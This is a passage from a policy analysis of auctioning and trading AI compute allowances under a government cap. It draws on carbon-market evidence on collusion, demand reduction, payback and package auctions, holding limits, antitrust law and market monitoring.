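| Format | Auction price without chat | Auction price with chat | Resale price with chat | Share of possible price cut achieved with chat |
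|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 3.21 | 2.66 | 2.86 | 59% |
| Pay-as-bid | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 46% |
| Clock | 2.75 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 81% |

Letting bidders chat significantly reduced revenue in the uniform-price and clock auctions, but not in the pay-as-bid auctions. With chat, 38% of the clock auctions ended at the reserve price. Bidders in a clock auction only have to agree on quantities, while bidders in a sealed-bid auction also have to coordinate prices. One participant noted that the price kept coming out the same and suggested that everyone start with the quantities they had finished with last time, which would get them the same permits without the rise in price.

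The experimenters did not tell bidders in the clock auctions how much demand exceeded supply after each round. The auctions might have gone even worse for the seller if bidders had known.

Even without chat, revenue was lower with six bidders than with twelve, after adjusting for the size of the market. Burtraw and colleagues see this as a sign of tacit collusion. But they changed several features at once, and a bidder acting alone also has more reason to bid below what permits are worth to it when it has fewer competitors. The comparison between sessions with and without chat is cleaner because both used the same rules and the same sets of costs.

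Collusion mainly reduced revenue. Permit use achieved about 95% of the maximum possible value with chat and 96% without it, but in the clock auctions with chat, permits resold for about 28% more than they had cost at auction. A regulator that relied on the auction price would have underestimated how tight the cap was.

The students didn't risk prosecution for colluding, so real bidders might be more cautious. But they also have more than two minutes to work out a plan, and far more money at stake.

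Burtraw and colleagues list several features of carbon auctions that make collusion easier. The same firms bid regularly, their costs change little between auctions, and a bidder whose low bid fails can buy permits later. Firms can also disguise an appeal to bid less as concern for the environment. The point about stable costs probably doesn't apply to developers, whose needs change too quickly. But a developer could easily present an appeal to bid for fewer permits as concern for safety, and might mean it.

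### Permits as support for a product cartel

Firms that want to raise the price of their product have to limit output, but each is tempted to produce more than its share. Karl-Martin Ehrhart, Christian Hoppe and Andreas Löschel argued in 2008 that emissions trading can help such firms collude tacitly. A higher permit price raises the cost of each extra unit of output, so every firm chooses to produce less.

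In this example, two producers each have 4 free permits, need one permit per unit of output and have no other costs. The product price is 12 minus their total output. If each chooses its output independently and the permit price is p, each produces (12 − p)/3.

| | All 8 permits available | Each firm leaves one permit unused |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price | 0 | 3 |
| Output of each firm | 4 | 3 |
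| Product price | 4 | 6 |
| Profit of each firm | 16 | 18 |

When all the permits are available, the permit price is zero. When each firm sets one aside, the price rises to 3 and total output falls from 8 to 6, which is what a monopolist would produce. The firms never have to discuss output or the product price. If they give up the permits for good at the start of the year, they can't easily reverse the decision later.

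Each firm would still raise its profit from 18 to 20 by using its fourth permit while the other kept its promise. The firms therefore need repeated contact to sustain the agreement, as in any cartel. But a permit registry may be easier to monitor than a competitor's production, and a firm that gives up permits looks public-spirited.

The example would apply almost directly to a cap on inference. Under a cap on training, developers that agreed to leave allowances unused would instead delay new models and could sell their old ones for longer. Customers would be worse off, though a regulator concerned only with risk might welcome the delay.

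### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

American courts already have a case about AI developers and a joint slowdown. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), describes a lawsuit in which subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers say much of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded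 in support.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, so their case depends heavily on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. Telekom Austria's announcement was much more specific than those statements, since it named a quantity and threatened to retaliate. Altman's response, as Huamani quotes it, welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements but did not promise to train less. Press coverage reported no ruling on the claims by early December 2026.

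In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asks for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think the companies needed to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The request met strong resistance in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. But the idea had some support in Congress, where senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add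 AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### What existing antitrust law allows

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others under the "rule of reason" by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities would probably fall under the rule of reason. A plain agreement to train fewer models looks more like a limit on output, which courts usually condemn without this weighing.

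A safety motive might not make a collusive agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the society was assuming that competition itself was harmful.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert cited this precedent as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked its panel whether companies that coordinate a slowdown for safety should get special protection. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One contributor warned that industries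 have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

Others worry more that useful cooperation won't happen. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust cases may deter developers from testing safety jointly and sharing information. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers can already cooperate more than one would think from the debate (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

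These positions can be reconciled because sharing test results doesn't require anyone to limit output. A narrow exemption or clear guidance could cover it without permitting a joint slowdown. The Department of Justice and the FTC were already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### What a government cap would change

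Under a permit law, developers would not need to agree privately on the total amount of training, because the government would set the cap. A developer that stayed within its allowances would be obeying the law. Developers could also lobby together for a cap, because American courts generally protect joint requests to the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on the pace of development, which would avoid much of the problem with a voluntary slowdown.

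The cap would not protect agreements on anything the government had left to competition. Developers would probably break the law if they agreed on their bids, divided the allowances among themselves before an auction or jointly refused to sell to a newcomer. Bid-rigging is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. If developers thought the cap was too loose and agreed to leave a fifth of their allowances unused, they would face much the same accusation as in the 2026 lawsuit.

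One developer may sell allowances to another, but a contract that also required the buyer to delay a model could be an illegal restraint of trade. Sharing detailed training plans during the negotiations would also be risky, because it could help the two developers coordinate their bids.

Congress would need to say whether antitrust law still applied to the allowance market. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out antitrust claims over the sale of new shares because they conflicted with securities regulation. Developers accused of rigging allowance auctions could try a similar argument, which would be much harder to win if the permit law expressly preserved antitrust claims.

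Even with such a clause, antitrust law would not reach much anticompetitive conduct. A developer that decided on its own to keep spare allowances from a rival would usually be acting legally unless it had, or was close to having, a monopoly. Prosecutors would also struggle to win a case against five developers that each stopped bidding once they reached a fifth of the allowances, if they had never discussed it.

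## Auctions that work with few bidders

Each developer could lower the auction price on its own, without an illegal agreement, by asking for fewer allowances than it needs. A regulator can make this unprofitable by changing what the winners pay. The best-known remedy, however, relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI training: that each additional allowance is worth less to a bidder than the one before, and that bidders don't care who gets the rest.

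### Bidding low and staying out

Suppose two bidders, A and B, compete for 2 permits in a uniform-price auction. Each values another permit at 2 minus the number it already holds. If both bid their true values, each buys 1 permit at a price of 1. Each also has to cut 1 unit of emissions, which costs 0.5, so its total cost is 1.5.

Now suppose A understates its demand while B stays honest. At a price of p, B wants 2 − p permits and leaves p for A. A can therefore buy *e* permits at a price of *e*, for a total cost of

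e² + (2 − e)²/2.

Bidder A minimizes its total cost by buying 2/3 of a permit at a price of 2/3. Economists call this strategy bid shading or demand reduction. A has to cut more emissions, but it pays only 0.44 for permits instead of 1, and its total cost falls to 1.33. Government revenue falls from 2 to 1.33.

A could also stay out of the auction and buy from B afterwards, as Montero points out. B then faces no competition and gets both permits for free. If A can set the resale price, it again buys 2/3 of a permit at 2/3, and its total cost is again 1.33. But the government receives nothing, and B earns more from selling to A than it spends on cutting its own emissions.

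Montero shows this for a large bidder facing a fringe and doesn't claim that it holds with two large bidders. If B could bargain over the resale price, staying out would be less attractive. Staying out would be even riskier for an AI developer, because the winners might refuse to sell to a rival. Shading bids inside the auction avoids that risk.

When both bidders bid below their true values on some items, the price can fall to zero. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two bidders and two identical items. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the highest losing bid sets the price. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for one item and zero for the other, so each wins one item and pays nothing.

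Neither bidder gains by competing for the second item. If a bidder with a value of $80 raises its second bid from zero to $1, its 1% chance of winning another item is worth about 80 cents, but it has a 99% chance of paying $1 more for the first item. The two items produce an average total value of $100 in this equilibrium, compared with $133 if the bidder with the higher value won both. The example also has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid their true values, but it disappears if the second item is worth less to each bidder than the first.

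Ausubel and colleagues cite several laboratory and field experiments that found demand reduction. In sports card auctions, the reduction shrank as the number of bidders grew but didn't disappear.

*Carbon auctions, energy markets & market power* (Dormady, 2014) tested a permit auction combined with an electricity market. Dominant firms could raise the electricity price and lower the permit price at the same time by holding back generating capacity and bidding for fewer permits. This was more profitable than hoarding permits to exclude rivals. A later experiment, *Carbon Auction Revenue and Market Power* (Dormady, 2016), found that government revenue was substantially lower even when market concentration rose only moderately.

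The combined strategy would carry over to a cap on inference. Under a cap on training, only the low bidding would.

The auction price can also be too low when companies buy through financial intermediaries. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) presents a model in which, at the same auction price, a company demands exactly half as many permits through an intermediary as it would by bidding directly. A regulator that wants an informative price would do well to let companies bid for themselves.

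### An auction with paybacks

Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, proposed returning part of the auction revenue to bidders in a way that makes honest bidding their best strategy. With A and B competing for 2 permits, the auction works as follows:

1. Each bidder submits a schedule of how many permits it would buy at every price. An honest bidder asks for 2 − p.
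2. The regulator adds up the schedules and finds the price at which demand equals supply. Here total demand is 4 − 2p, so the price is 1 and each bidder wins 1 permit.
3. The regulator works out each bidder's residual supply, the number of permits the others would leave for it at each price. B leaves p permits for A at a price of p.
4. A's final payment is the area under its residual supply curve up to the 1 permit it won, which is ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. At the clearing price A owes 1, so it gets a rebate of 0.5.

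The residual supply curve shows what each fraction of a permit would have been worth to B, so A pays exactly what B loses. A's total cost is 0.5 for the permit plus 0.5 for emissions cuts, or 1.

With paybacks, A pays e²/2 for *e* permits. Its total cost is e²/2 + (2 − e)²/2, which is lowest when *e* is 1. The table compares A's options when B bids honestly.

| What A does | Permits A uses | A's total cost at a uniform price | A's total cost with paybacks |
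|---|---|---|---|
| Bids honestly | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Understates its demand | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Overstates its demand | 4/3 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Stays out and buys from B | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In this kind of auction with two bidders, each bidder's own schedule affects how many permits it wins, but the price it pays for each fraction of a permit depends only on the other's schedule. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding honestly, whatever the other does, and doesn't have to guess the other's plans. The regulator doesn't need to know the bidders' abatement costs.

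An ascending "clinching" auction leads to the same payments. As the price rises from 0 to 1, B's demand falls, and A immediately wins each fraction of a permit that B gives up and pays the price at that moment. *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) adapts this kind of auction to carbon offsets. It also cites an experiment by Cong and Wei suggesting that ascending auctions can be more efficient than uniform-price auctions but may be more vulnerable to collusion.

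### Five polluters on the Bio-Bio River

Montero applied the payback auction to the Chilean river with three paper mills and two wastewater plants. The regulator wants to keep dissolved oxygen at or above 8.35 milligrams per litre at a control point downstream. Holding every source to the same concentration of pollution would achieve this at a cost of $11.7 million a year.

In the simulated auction, the five polluters spend $6.2 million a year on compliance, about $3.8 million of it on cleaning up and the other $2.5 million on permits from the government. Permit payments are only a transfer, so the real saving over the uniform standard is larger than the difference in compliance costs. Cleaning up costs less than under the standard because the auction takes account of where each source is and how cheaply it can cut pollution. Celpac, a mill about 18 kilometres from the control point, would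 spend $5.2 million under the uniform standard but less than $2,000 on cleaning up after the auction.

One mill, Inforsa, would pay more than under the uniform standard because it would spend about the same on cleaning up and also have to buy permits. To reduce such losses, Montero suggests an additional refund to each firm, calculated from what the other firms would have paid if that firm hadn't taken part. The refund doesn't depend on the firm's own bid, so it doesn't change the incentive to bid honestly. With the refund, the five polluters' net permit payments fall to about $0.4 million.

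These figures come from estimated cost curves and assume that everyone bids honestly. They show how much a well-run auction could save on such a river, but not how real managers would bid.

### What the paybacks cost

The government gives up half of its revenue in the two-bidder example, but this overstates the cost of paybacks. The paybacks shrink quickly as the number of bidders grows, and a uniform-price auction wouldn't raise the full amount, because bidders would bid less than the permits are worth to them.

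The table extends the example to more bidders with the same values and one permit for sale per bidder. The column for shaded bids uses the straight-line schedules from the earlier model of markets without a fringe, which give a price of 1 − 1/(n − 2) with *n* bidders. With paybacks, the average payment is 1 − 1/(2(n − 1)).

| Bidders | Uniform price, honest bids | Uniform price, shaded bids | Average payment with paybacks |
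|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With five similar developers, paybacks would raise about 30% more revenue than a uniform-price auction with shaded bids. Ausubel and colleagues prove that when similar bidders have linearly falling values, an auction with this payment rule raises more than a uniform-price auction, and a pay-as-bid auction raises more still.

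Pay-as-bid is also much simpler, and it performed best when Burtraw and colleagues let bidders communicate. *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions* (Pycia and Woodward, 2023) compares well-designed pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions and also favours pay-as-bid on revenue. But bidders still bid less than the permits are worth to them, and if bidders differ, the permits may not go to those who value them most. Ausubel and colleagues find that neither format is always better.

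Bidders with more influence over the price get larger discounts, which is hard to explain to the public. On the Bio-Bio River, Inforsa would get back 49% of what it paid at the clearing price, while the smallest source would get back 0.2%. In a compute auction, the largest developers would probably pay less per allowance than a start-up. Each rebate also depends on the other bidders' schedules, so a developer couldn't check its bill without seeing its competitors' bids.

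Paybacks don't prevent the cartel that Montero describes, in which one member bids for the whole group. The cartel wouldn't raise the cost of the emissions cuts, but without a reserve price the government would lose all its revenue.

### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator that finds paybacks too complicated could keep the uniform-price auction and set a price floor. Goldner, Immorlica and Lucier (2019), in *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition*, study auctions with a cap on permits, a price floor and a price ceiling. If demand at the floor price is below the cap, the regulator sells fewer permits. If demand at the ceiling price is above the cap, it sells extra permits at the ceiling. They measure welfare as the permits' value to firms minus the harm to society from pollution.

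In one example, each of two permits causes harm of 9. Firm 1 values both permits at 10 each, and firm 2 values its first at 6 and its second at 1. If both firms bid honestly, firm 1 wins both permits and pays the highest losing bid, 6, for each. Welfare is then 20 − 18 = 2. But firm 1 can raise its profit from 8 to 9 by bidding for only one permit, which lowers the price to 1. Firm 2 then wins the other permit, and welfare falls to 16 − 18 = −2, so society would have been better off without the auction.

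A price floor of 9 solves the problem. Firm 2 won't pay that much, and firm 1 can no longer push the price down by asking for less, so firm 1 buys both permits. Goldner and colleagues call a floor "safe" if it is at least the average harm per permit when the regulator sells the whole cap. They prove that with a safe floor and no ceiling, welfare in any equilibrium is at least 1/3.15, or about 32%, of what the same auction would achieve with honest bids. This is a worst-case guarantee, so typical results could be much better.

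A safe floor can rule out useful sales, so the paper also compares safe auctions with the best possible combination of cap, floor and ceiling under honest bidding. A well-chosen safe auction achieves at least a fixed fraction of that benchmark, after subtracting what the regulator could achieve by selling to a single firm. The guarantee is therefore weak if one firm accounts for most of the benefit. In the paper's example of a dominant firm with very unpredictable demand, every safe auction does badly.

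The proof also assumes that the regulator knows how much harm each number of permits would cause and the likely range of firms' demand. Firms' values must be independent of one another, each further permit must be worth less to a firm than the last, and firms must not bid above their values. The model leaves out resale.

A compute regulator would struggle to meet these conditions, mainly because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from one more unit of training. The values developers place on permits would also tend to rise and fall together as methods improve. Still, even a rough price floor would limit how much a developer could gain by bidding low. A price ceiling fits a safety cap less well because it lets training exceed the cap whenever demand is high, which would defeat the purpose of a hard limit like Plan A's.

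### Giving away permits to raise the price

Some regulators give firms free permits but require the firms to sell them at auction and buy back what they need. California's carbon market uses such consignment auctions. A firm selling permits in the auction earns more when the price is higher, so it has less reason to bid low.

*Demand reduction and initial endowments in consignment auctions* (Kiho Yoon, 2026) gives an example, scaled up here to 100 permits. Firm 1 values every permit at $10 million, and firm 2 values up to 20 permits at $6 million each. Firm 1 can leave 20 permits to firm 2 and take the other 80 at a price of zero, for a gain of $800 million. Or it can outbid firm 2 and buy all 100 at $6 million each, for a gain of $400 million plus the income from its own consigned permits.

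| | Firm 1 receives 60 free permits | Firm 1 receives 70 free permits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's gain from bidding low | $800 million | $800 million |
| Firm 1's gain from outbidding firm 2 | $760 million | $820 million |
| Auction price | $0 | $6 million |
| Permits firm 1 wins | 80 | 100 |
| Government revenue | $0 | $120 million |

Firm 2 receives 10 free permits in both cases. The government gives away 10 more permits and still earns more, because it can sell its remaining 20 at a higher price. In general, Yoon finds that more free permits never lower the price, but they can raise or lower revenue and efficiency.

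The price is higher because firm 1 buys every permit. That is efficient in the model, where firm 1 values each permit more than any other bidder does, but a regulator selling compute allowances might not want one developer to win them all.

### Bidding for a whole training run

A developer that needs a large block of allowances for one training run may find a smaller number worthless. Suppose the regulator sells 100 allowances to three developers. A needs all 100 for a run worth $900 million. B can use 50, worth $500 million, and C can use 50, worth $300 million. The best outcome is for A to win them all.

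In a uniform-price auction, A might bid $9 million for each of the 100 allowances it needs for a run worth $900 million. If B bids $10 million each for 50, A wins only the other 50 and pays $450 million for allowances it can't use. To be sure of winning all 100, A would have to bid above $10 million each and pay $1 billion, more than the run is worth. A would therefore probably not bid, and B and C would win.

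Package bidding removes this risk by letting developers make all-or-nothing bids for a block. The regulator compares A's $900 million with the $800 million that B and C offer together, and A wins. Under the payback principle, A pays what its win costs the others, which is $800 million. A developer could also submit several alternative bids, such as one for 100 allowances and a lower one for 80, and win at most one of them. With five developers and up to ten alternatives each, there are at most 161,051 combinations, which a computer can easily check.

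However, the government can receive less than a losing bidder offered. If C's run were worth $450 million, B and C would win with a combined value of $950 million. B would pay $900 million − $450 million = $450 million, and C would pay $900 million − $500 million = $400 million. The government would receive $850 million, which is $50 million less than A had offered.

Collusion can be worse still. In the original example, B and C could each bid $900 million for 50 allowances. They would win, and each would pay $900 million − $900 million = 0. Montero's claim that a cartel doesn't harm efficiency therefore doesn't apply to bids for packages. Auctioneers can fix both problems by raising the winners' payments to at least what the losers offered, but this again gives bidders some reason to bid less than the allowances are worth to them.

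*When Can Auctions Maximize Post-Auction Welfare?* (Kasberger, 2023) reports that governments have sold radio spectrum through combinatorial clock auctions, which end with a round much like this one. The format is therefore practical, but it is worth the trouble only if developers need fixed blocks. If they can easily train slightly smaller models, ordinary schedules would be enough.

### Bidding to keep others out

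Suppose instead that A's run is worth only $700 million, but A would lose $200 million if B and C trained their models. B's and C's runs are still worth $500 million and $300 million. A is willing to bid $900 million and wins for $800 million. It loses $100 million on the run but avoids the $200 million loss.

The regulator can't tell from the bids whether this is a bad result. If competition from B and C would have passed the $200 million on to customers through lower prices, the allowances have gone to the wrong developer. If B and C would have taken the $200 million from A's profit, their bids overstate what their training adds, and A should win. Jehiel and Moldovanu note in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that standard auctions can be inefficient when bidders care who else wins, and that some bidders may do better by staying away.

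Paybacks don't solve this problem. Kasberger models firms that buy licences to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. If there are at least three firms and each additional licence lowers costs by less than the last, a licence's value to a firm depends on how the others share the rest, so no bid is best in all circumstances.

Honest bidding still works with two firms, but even then the auction maximises the firms' combined profits, not the benefit to customers. In Kasberger's example with two identical firms, the outcome is worst for customers when the product market is small, because one firm wins every licence, and best when the market is larger, because the firms split the licences equally.

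A government that cared mainly about revenue could make matters worse. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows that a seller sometimes earns the most by not selling. Its main example is Ukraine, which received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave up its nuclear arsenal. Suppose a block of allowances is worth $100 million to a newcomer whose entry would cost each of three established developers $80 million. By threatening to sell to the newcomer if any of them refused to pay, the government could collect up to $240 million for keeping the allowances off the market.

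A newcomer that needs a minimum number of allowances may also end up with too few to use. In a version of Kasberger's model with such a firm, the others want it to win as many licences as possible without reaching the minimum, because it then can't compete with them and their other rivals can't get the licences it holds. A package bid would protect the newcomer from paying for a useless part of a block, but established developers could still outbid it. In *Game theory analysis for carbon auction market through electricity market coupling*, Bossy, Maïzi and Pourtallier (2018) recognise that electricity producers may buy permits to deny them to others, and their model limits each producer's purchases according to how much it can emit.

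## Holding limits, disclosure and market monitoring

Even a well-designed auction can't stop a developer from buying more allowances afterwards and keeping them. Carbon regulators have rules against this, but wrote them for markets with dozens or hundreds of participants.

### California's limits

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs a carbon market linked to Quebec's. It limits how many current allowances a firm may hold at any time. CARB calculates the holding limit as

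0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × (annual budget − 25 million).

A firm may hold up to 10% of the first 25 million allowances issued for the year and 2.5% of the rest. The two markets' combined budget for 2026 is 303.08 million allowances, so the limit is 9.452 million, or about 3% of the year's supply.

Some companies need more allowances than the holding limit permits to cover their own emissions. They can put the extra allowances in a compliance account, where an amount based on their verified emissions is exempt from the limit. They can't take those allowances out again to sell, so they can't use the exemption to speculate, but they can still use it to keep allowances away from a rival.

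CARB's *Final Regulation Order* also limits purchases at each auction. A company that has to surrender allowances may buy up to 25% of those on offer, and a purely financial trader may buy up to 4%.

CARB enforces the limits mainly by rejecting bids and transfers that would break them. A firm can still exceed its holding limit on 1 January, when allowances dated for the new year start to count as current. It then has five business days to get back under the limit before CARB may auction the excess. CARB can penalize firms for breaches and bar them from auctions for giving false information.

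CARB's board approved changes to the market in May 2026, according to its *Updated Informative Digest*, and ICAP gave 1 September as the planned start date. The changes keep the holding-limit formula and the purchase limits, but smaller annual budgets will lower the holding limit. Under the budgets proposed in January, the limit would fall to about 6.9 million by 2030.

### A bid limit and an independent monitor

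The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in eastern American states, relies more on judgement. It has no fixed holding limit, but a bidder and its affiliates may bid for at most 25% of the allowances in an auction. Applicants must disclose their corporate and bidding associations and reapply if these change, according to RGGI's *FAQs* (2026). The states can bar bidders that break the rules.

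The states also pay a consulting firm, Potomac Economics, to monitor the market, but it cannot fine anyone. Potomac Economics treats firms as affiliates if one owns the other, if they share a parent with a large interest in a power company, or if one has substantial control over the other's plant or buys its allowances.

Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation in the June 2026 auction. There were 55 bidders, and the largest buyer took 10% of the allowances. No power company accounted for more than 17% of expected demand.

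At the end of 2025, the ten largest investors held 23% of the 175 million RGGI allowances in circulation, and a single firm held nearly all of that share, according to the market monitor's *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (Potomac Economics, 2025). That firm probably held close to 40 million allowances, compared with a surplus of 48 million across the whole market. Investors with no emissions of their own held only about 4 million, so the firm must have needed some of its allowances for compliance.

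When one firm holds so much of the surplus, Potomac Economics checks whether the firm has a legitimate business purpose for the holding and whether it is likely to keep others from getting allowances. Potomac concluded that hoarding was not a significant concern, but its report does not name the firm or explain the holding. California's holding limit formula, applied to RGGI's 2025 cap, would have let the firm hold about 3.9 million allowances, plus those exempted to cover its own emissions.

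### The EU's rules on market abuse

In the EU, emission allowances have counted as financial instruments since 2018, so the Market Abuse Regulation applies to them. The regulation prohibits conduct such as insider dealing and manipulation but sets no maximum holding. A firm can break the rules by securing a dominant position over supply or demand if this fixes prices or creates unfair trading conditions, or is likely to. The same applies to firms that secure such a position together, even if they have different owners. National regulators must be able to fine companies for manipulation, and the maximum fine must be at least €15 million or 15% of the company's annual turnover.

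The largest emitters must also publish inside information about their plants, such as an unexpected shutdown that would reduce their need for allowances. The size threshold for this duty applies to the whole corporate group.

A rule against manipulation is easier to apply to a developer that buys up allowances and then dictates their price than to one that receives a generous free allocation and doesn't sell. The second developer can say it is saving its allowances for its next model.

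### The same limits with five developers

Without the exemption, California's holding limit would be unworkable for five developers, because even at 10% of the annual cap each, they could together hold only half of the allowances. With it, nearly every allowance would be exempt, and the limit would depend on how many allowances each developer could convince the regulator it needed. CARB bases the exemption on verified past emissions, but a developer's past training is a poor guide to its next run.

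Purchase limits have a different problem. The table shows what happens when five developers bid for all the allowances.

| Purchase limit | Most the five can bid for, as a share of supply | Share left for the fifth if the others buy as much as they can |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 22% | 110% | 12% |
| 25% | 125% | 0% |
| 30% | 150% | 0% |

If the limit is 25% of the permits, four of the five developers can buy them all and leave the fifth with none. A limit of 20% prevents this, but it also removes any reason to compete, because each developer can bid the reserve price and be sure of getting a fifth of the permits.

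Even the 25% limit makes it easier for bidders to keep prices low. In RGGI's June auction, firms bid for 2.4 times as many allowances as were for sale. Five developers with a 25% limit could together bid for at most 1.25 times the supply, so a small cut in each one's bid would bring the price down to the reserve.

A limit on total holdings can also cost more than the market power it prevents would. In the earlier example of five developers trading by schedule, efficient trade was worth $20 million, and market power reduced this to $18.75 million. If the developers start with equal allocations and none may hold more than a fifth of the total, none can buy, and they lose the whole $20 million. A limit that let each buy two more allowances would allow gains of only about $17.3 million, even if everyone traded competitively.

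### Who counts as one holder

Limits are easy to evade if a firm can divide its allowances among subsidiaries. CARB therefore assumes that firms act together if one has more than 50% ownership or control of the other, and makes them share one holding limit and one purchase limit. If the figure is between 20% and 50%, the firms must disclose the link but keep separate limits.

Many of the ownership links between AI companies are below 50%. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, and court filings reported in March 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14%. At those levels, Microsoft and OpenAI would have to disclose their link, but Google's stake in Anthropic would be too small to count, even though Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

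Ownership is also a poor measure of what a cloud company knows. CARB's rules link two firms if the same person has access to both firms' holdings or expected emissions, unless the firms obtain an exemption. A cloud company that schedules a developer's training has a good idea of how many allowances the developer will need. If an equivalent rule linked Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they would have to share a single 25% purchase limit, although they account for about 45% of the five developers' compute. They would also have to agree on how to divide the limit, and competition authorities would prefer that rivals not discuss this.

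A supply contract can also give a company control over allowances it does not own. For example, a cloud company might require a developer to get its consent before selling allowances. California prohibits firms from holding allowances under agreements that give someone else control over those allowances, and a compute regulator could copy this rule.

The regulator should probably treat control and information separately. Companies would share a holding limit if one controlled the other's allowance decisions. If a cloud company only knew a customer's plans, the regulator could require it to keep them from its own AI laboratory. That rule is hard to enforce, but it is better than making competitors share a limit.

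The rules for grouping firms under one holding limit can matter as much as the size of the limit. CARB estimated that its proposed changes to these rules would make firms release about 23 million allowances, more than twice the holding limit for one firm. To avoid a sudden fall in the price, it proposed giving newly grouped firms until the end of 2029 to divide their limits.

### What a monitor can detect

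The basic check is to compare each firm's holdings with its expected need, much as Hintermann did for European power companies. Potomac Economics can forecast a power plant's emissions from its past output and market conditions, but a developer's training is much harder to predict. If a developer normally uses 25% of the allowances and the forecast of its use could be wrong by 30%, the developer could keep 7.5% of all allowances idle without looking unusual. That might be enough to delay a competitor that needs 10%.

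A monitor can also compare the permit price with the marginal cost of cutting emissions. RGGI's *Market Monitor Reports* describe this as part of Potomac Economics' job. For a power plant, much of this cost depends on public fuel prices, but the value of one more unit of training depends on research results that developers keep secret. Even an accurate comparison can fail to show that too few allowances are being traded, as in the five-developer example, where the price was exactly right.

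Price swings are harder to interpret in a small market. Massachusetts has its own carbon market for power plants, with about ten bidders in each auction. Allowances sold for $22 in December 2025 (Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report on the Electricity Generator Emissions Limits Program* (2025)), $30 in March 2026 (Potomac Economics' *Auction 2026-2* (2026)) and about $20 in June (Potomac Economics' *Auction 2026-3* (2026)). The June auction offered more than twice as many allowances as the March auction, so the price could have fallen without any change in how firms behaved.

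Trades at unusual prices are worth investigating, but many have innocent explanations. Potomac Economics' *Report on the Secondary Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2026) found some transfers priced well above or below the market and suggested that the firms had agreed the terms earlier or as part of a larger deal. In California, about 7.5 million allowances were transferred without a stated price in the third quarter of 2024, and 85 million with one. Firms must now send CARB the contract when they report an unpriced transfer.

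Developers could easily hide the price of an allowance in a larger deal. Suppose a developer buys ten allowances from a cloud company for $20 million each and gets a $100 million discount on chip rental. The real price is $10 million per allowance, but anyone who sees only the allowance trade would think it was $20 million.

Monitors also have to watch related markets. Suppose a firm plans to buy 5 million allowances at auction. It first sells futures on 1 million, which pushes the futures price down by $2, and other bidders lower their auction bids by the same amount. The firm saves $10 million at the auction and loses $2 million on the futures when the price recovers. Potomac Economics considers other buyers the best protection, because they have good reason to buy when futures become too cheap. With only five developers, there might not be enough other buyers.

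To run these checks, a compute regulator would need to know each developer's holdings, its contracts for future delivery, and the size and start date of its planned runs. It would also need metered records of training and copies of any contract that combined allowances with chips, shares or loans. It could compare the metered records with the plans and ask for an explanation from any developer that kept reserving allowances for runs that never started.

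### Should the regulator publish positions?

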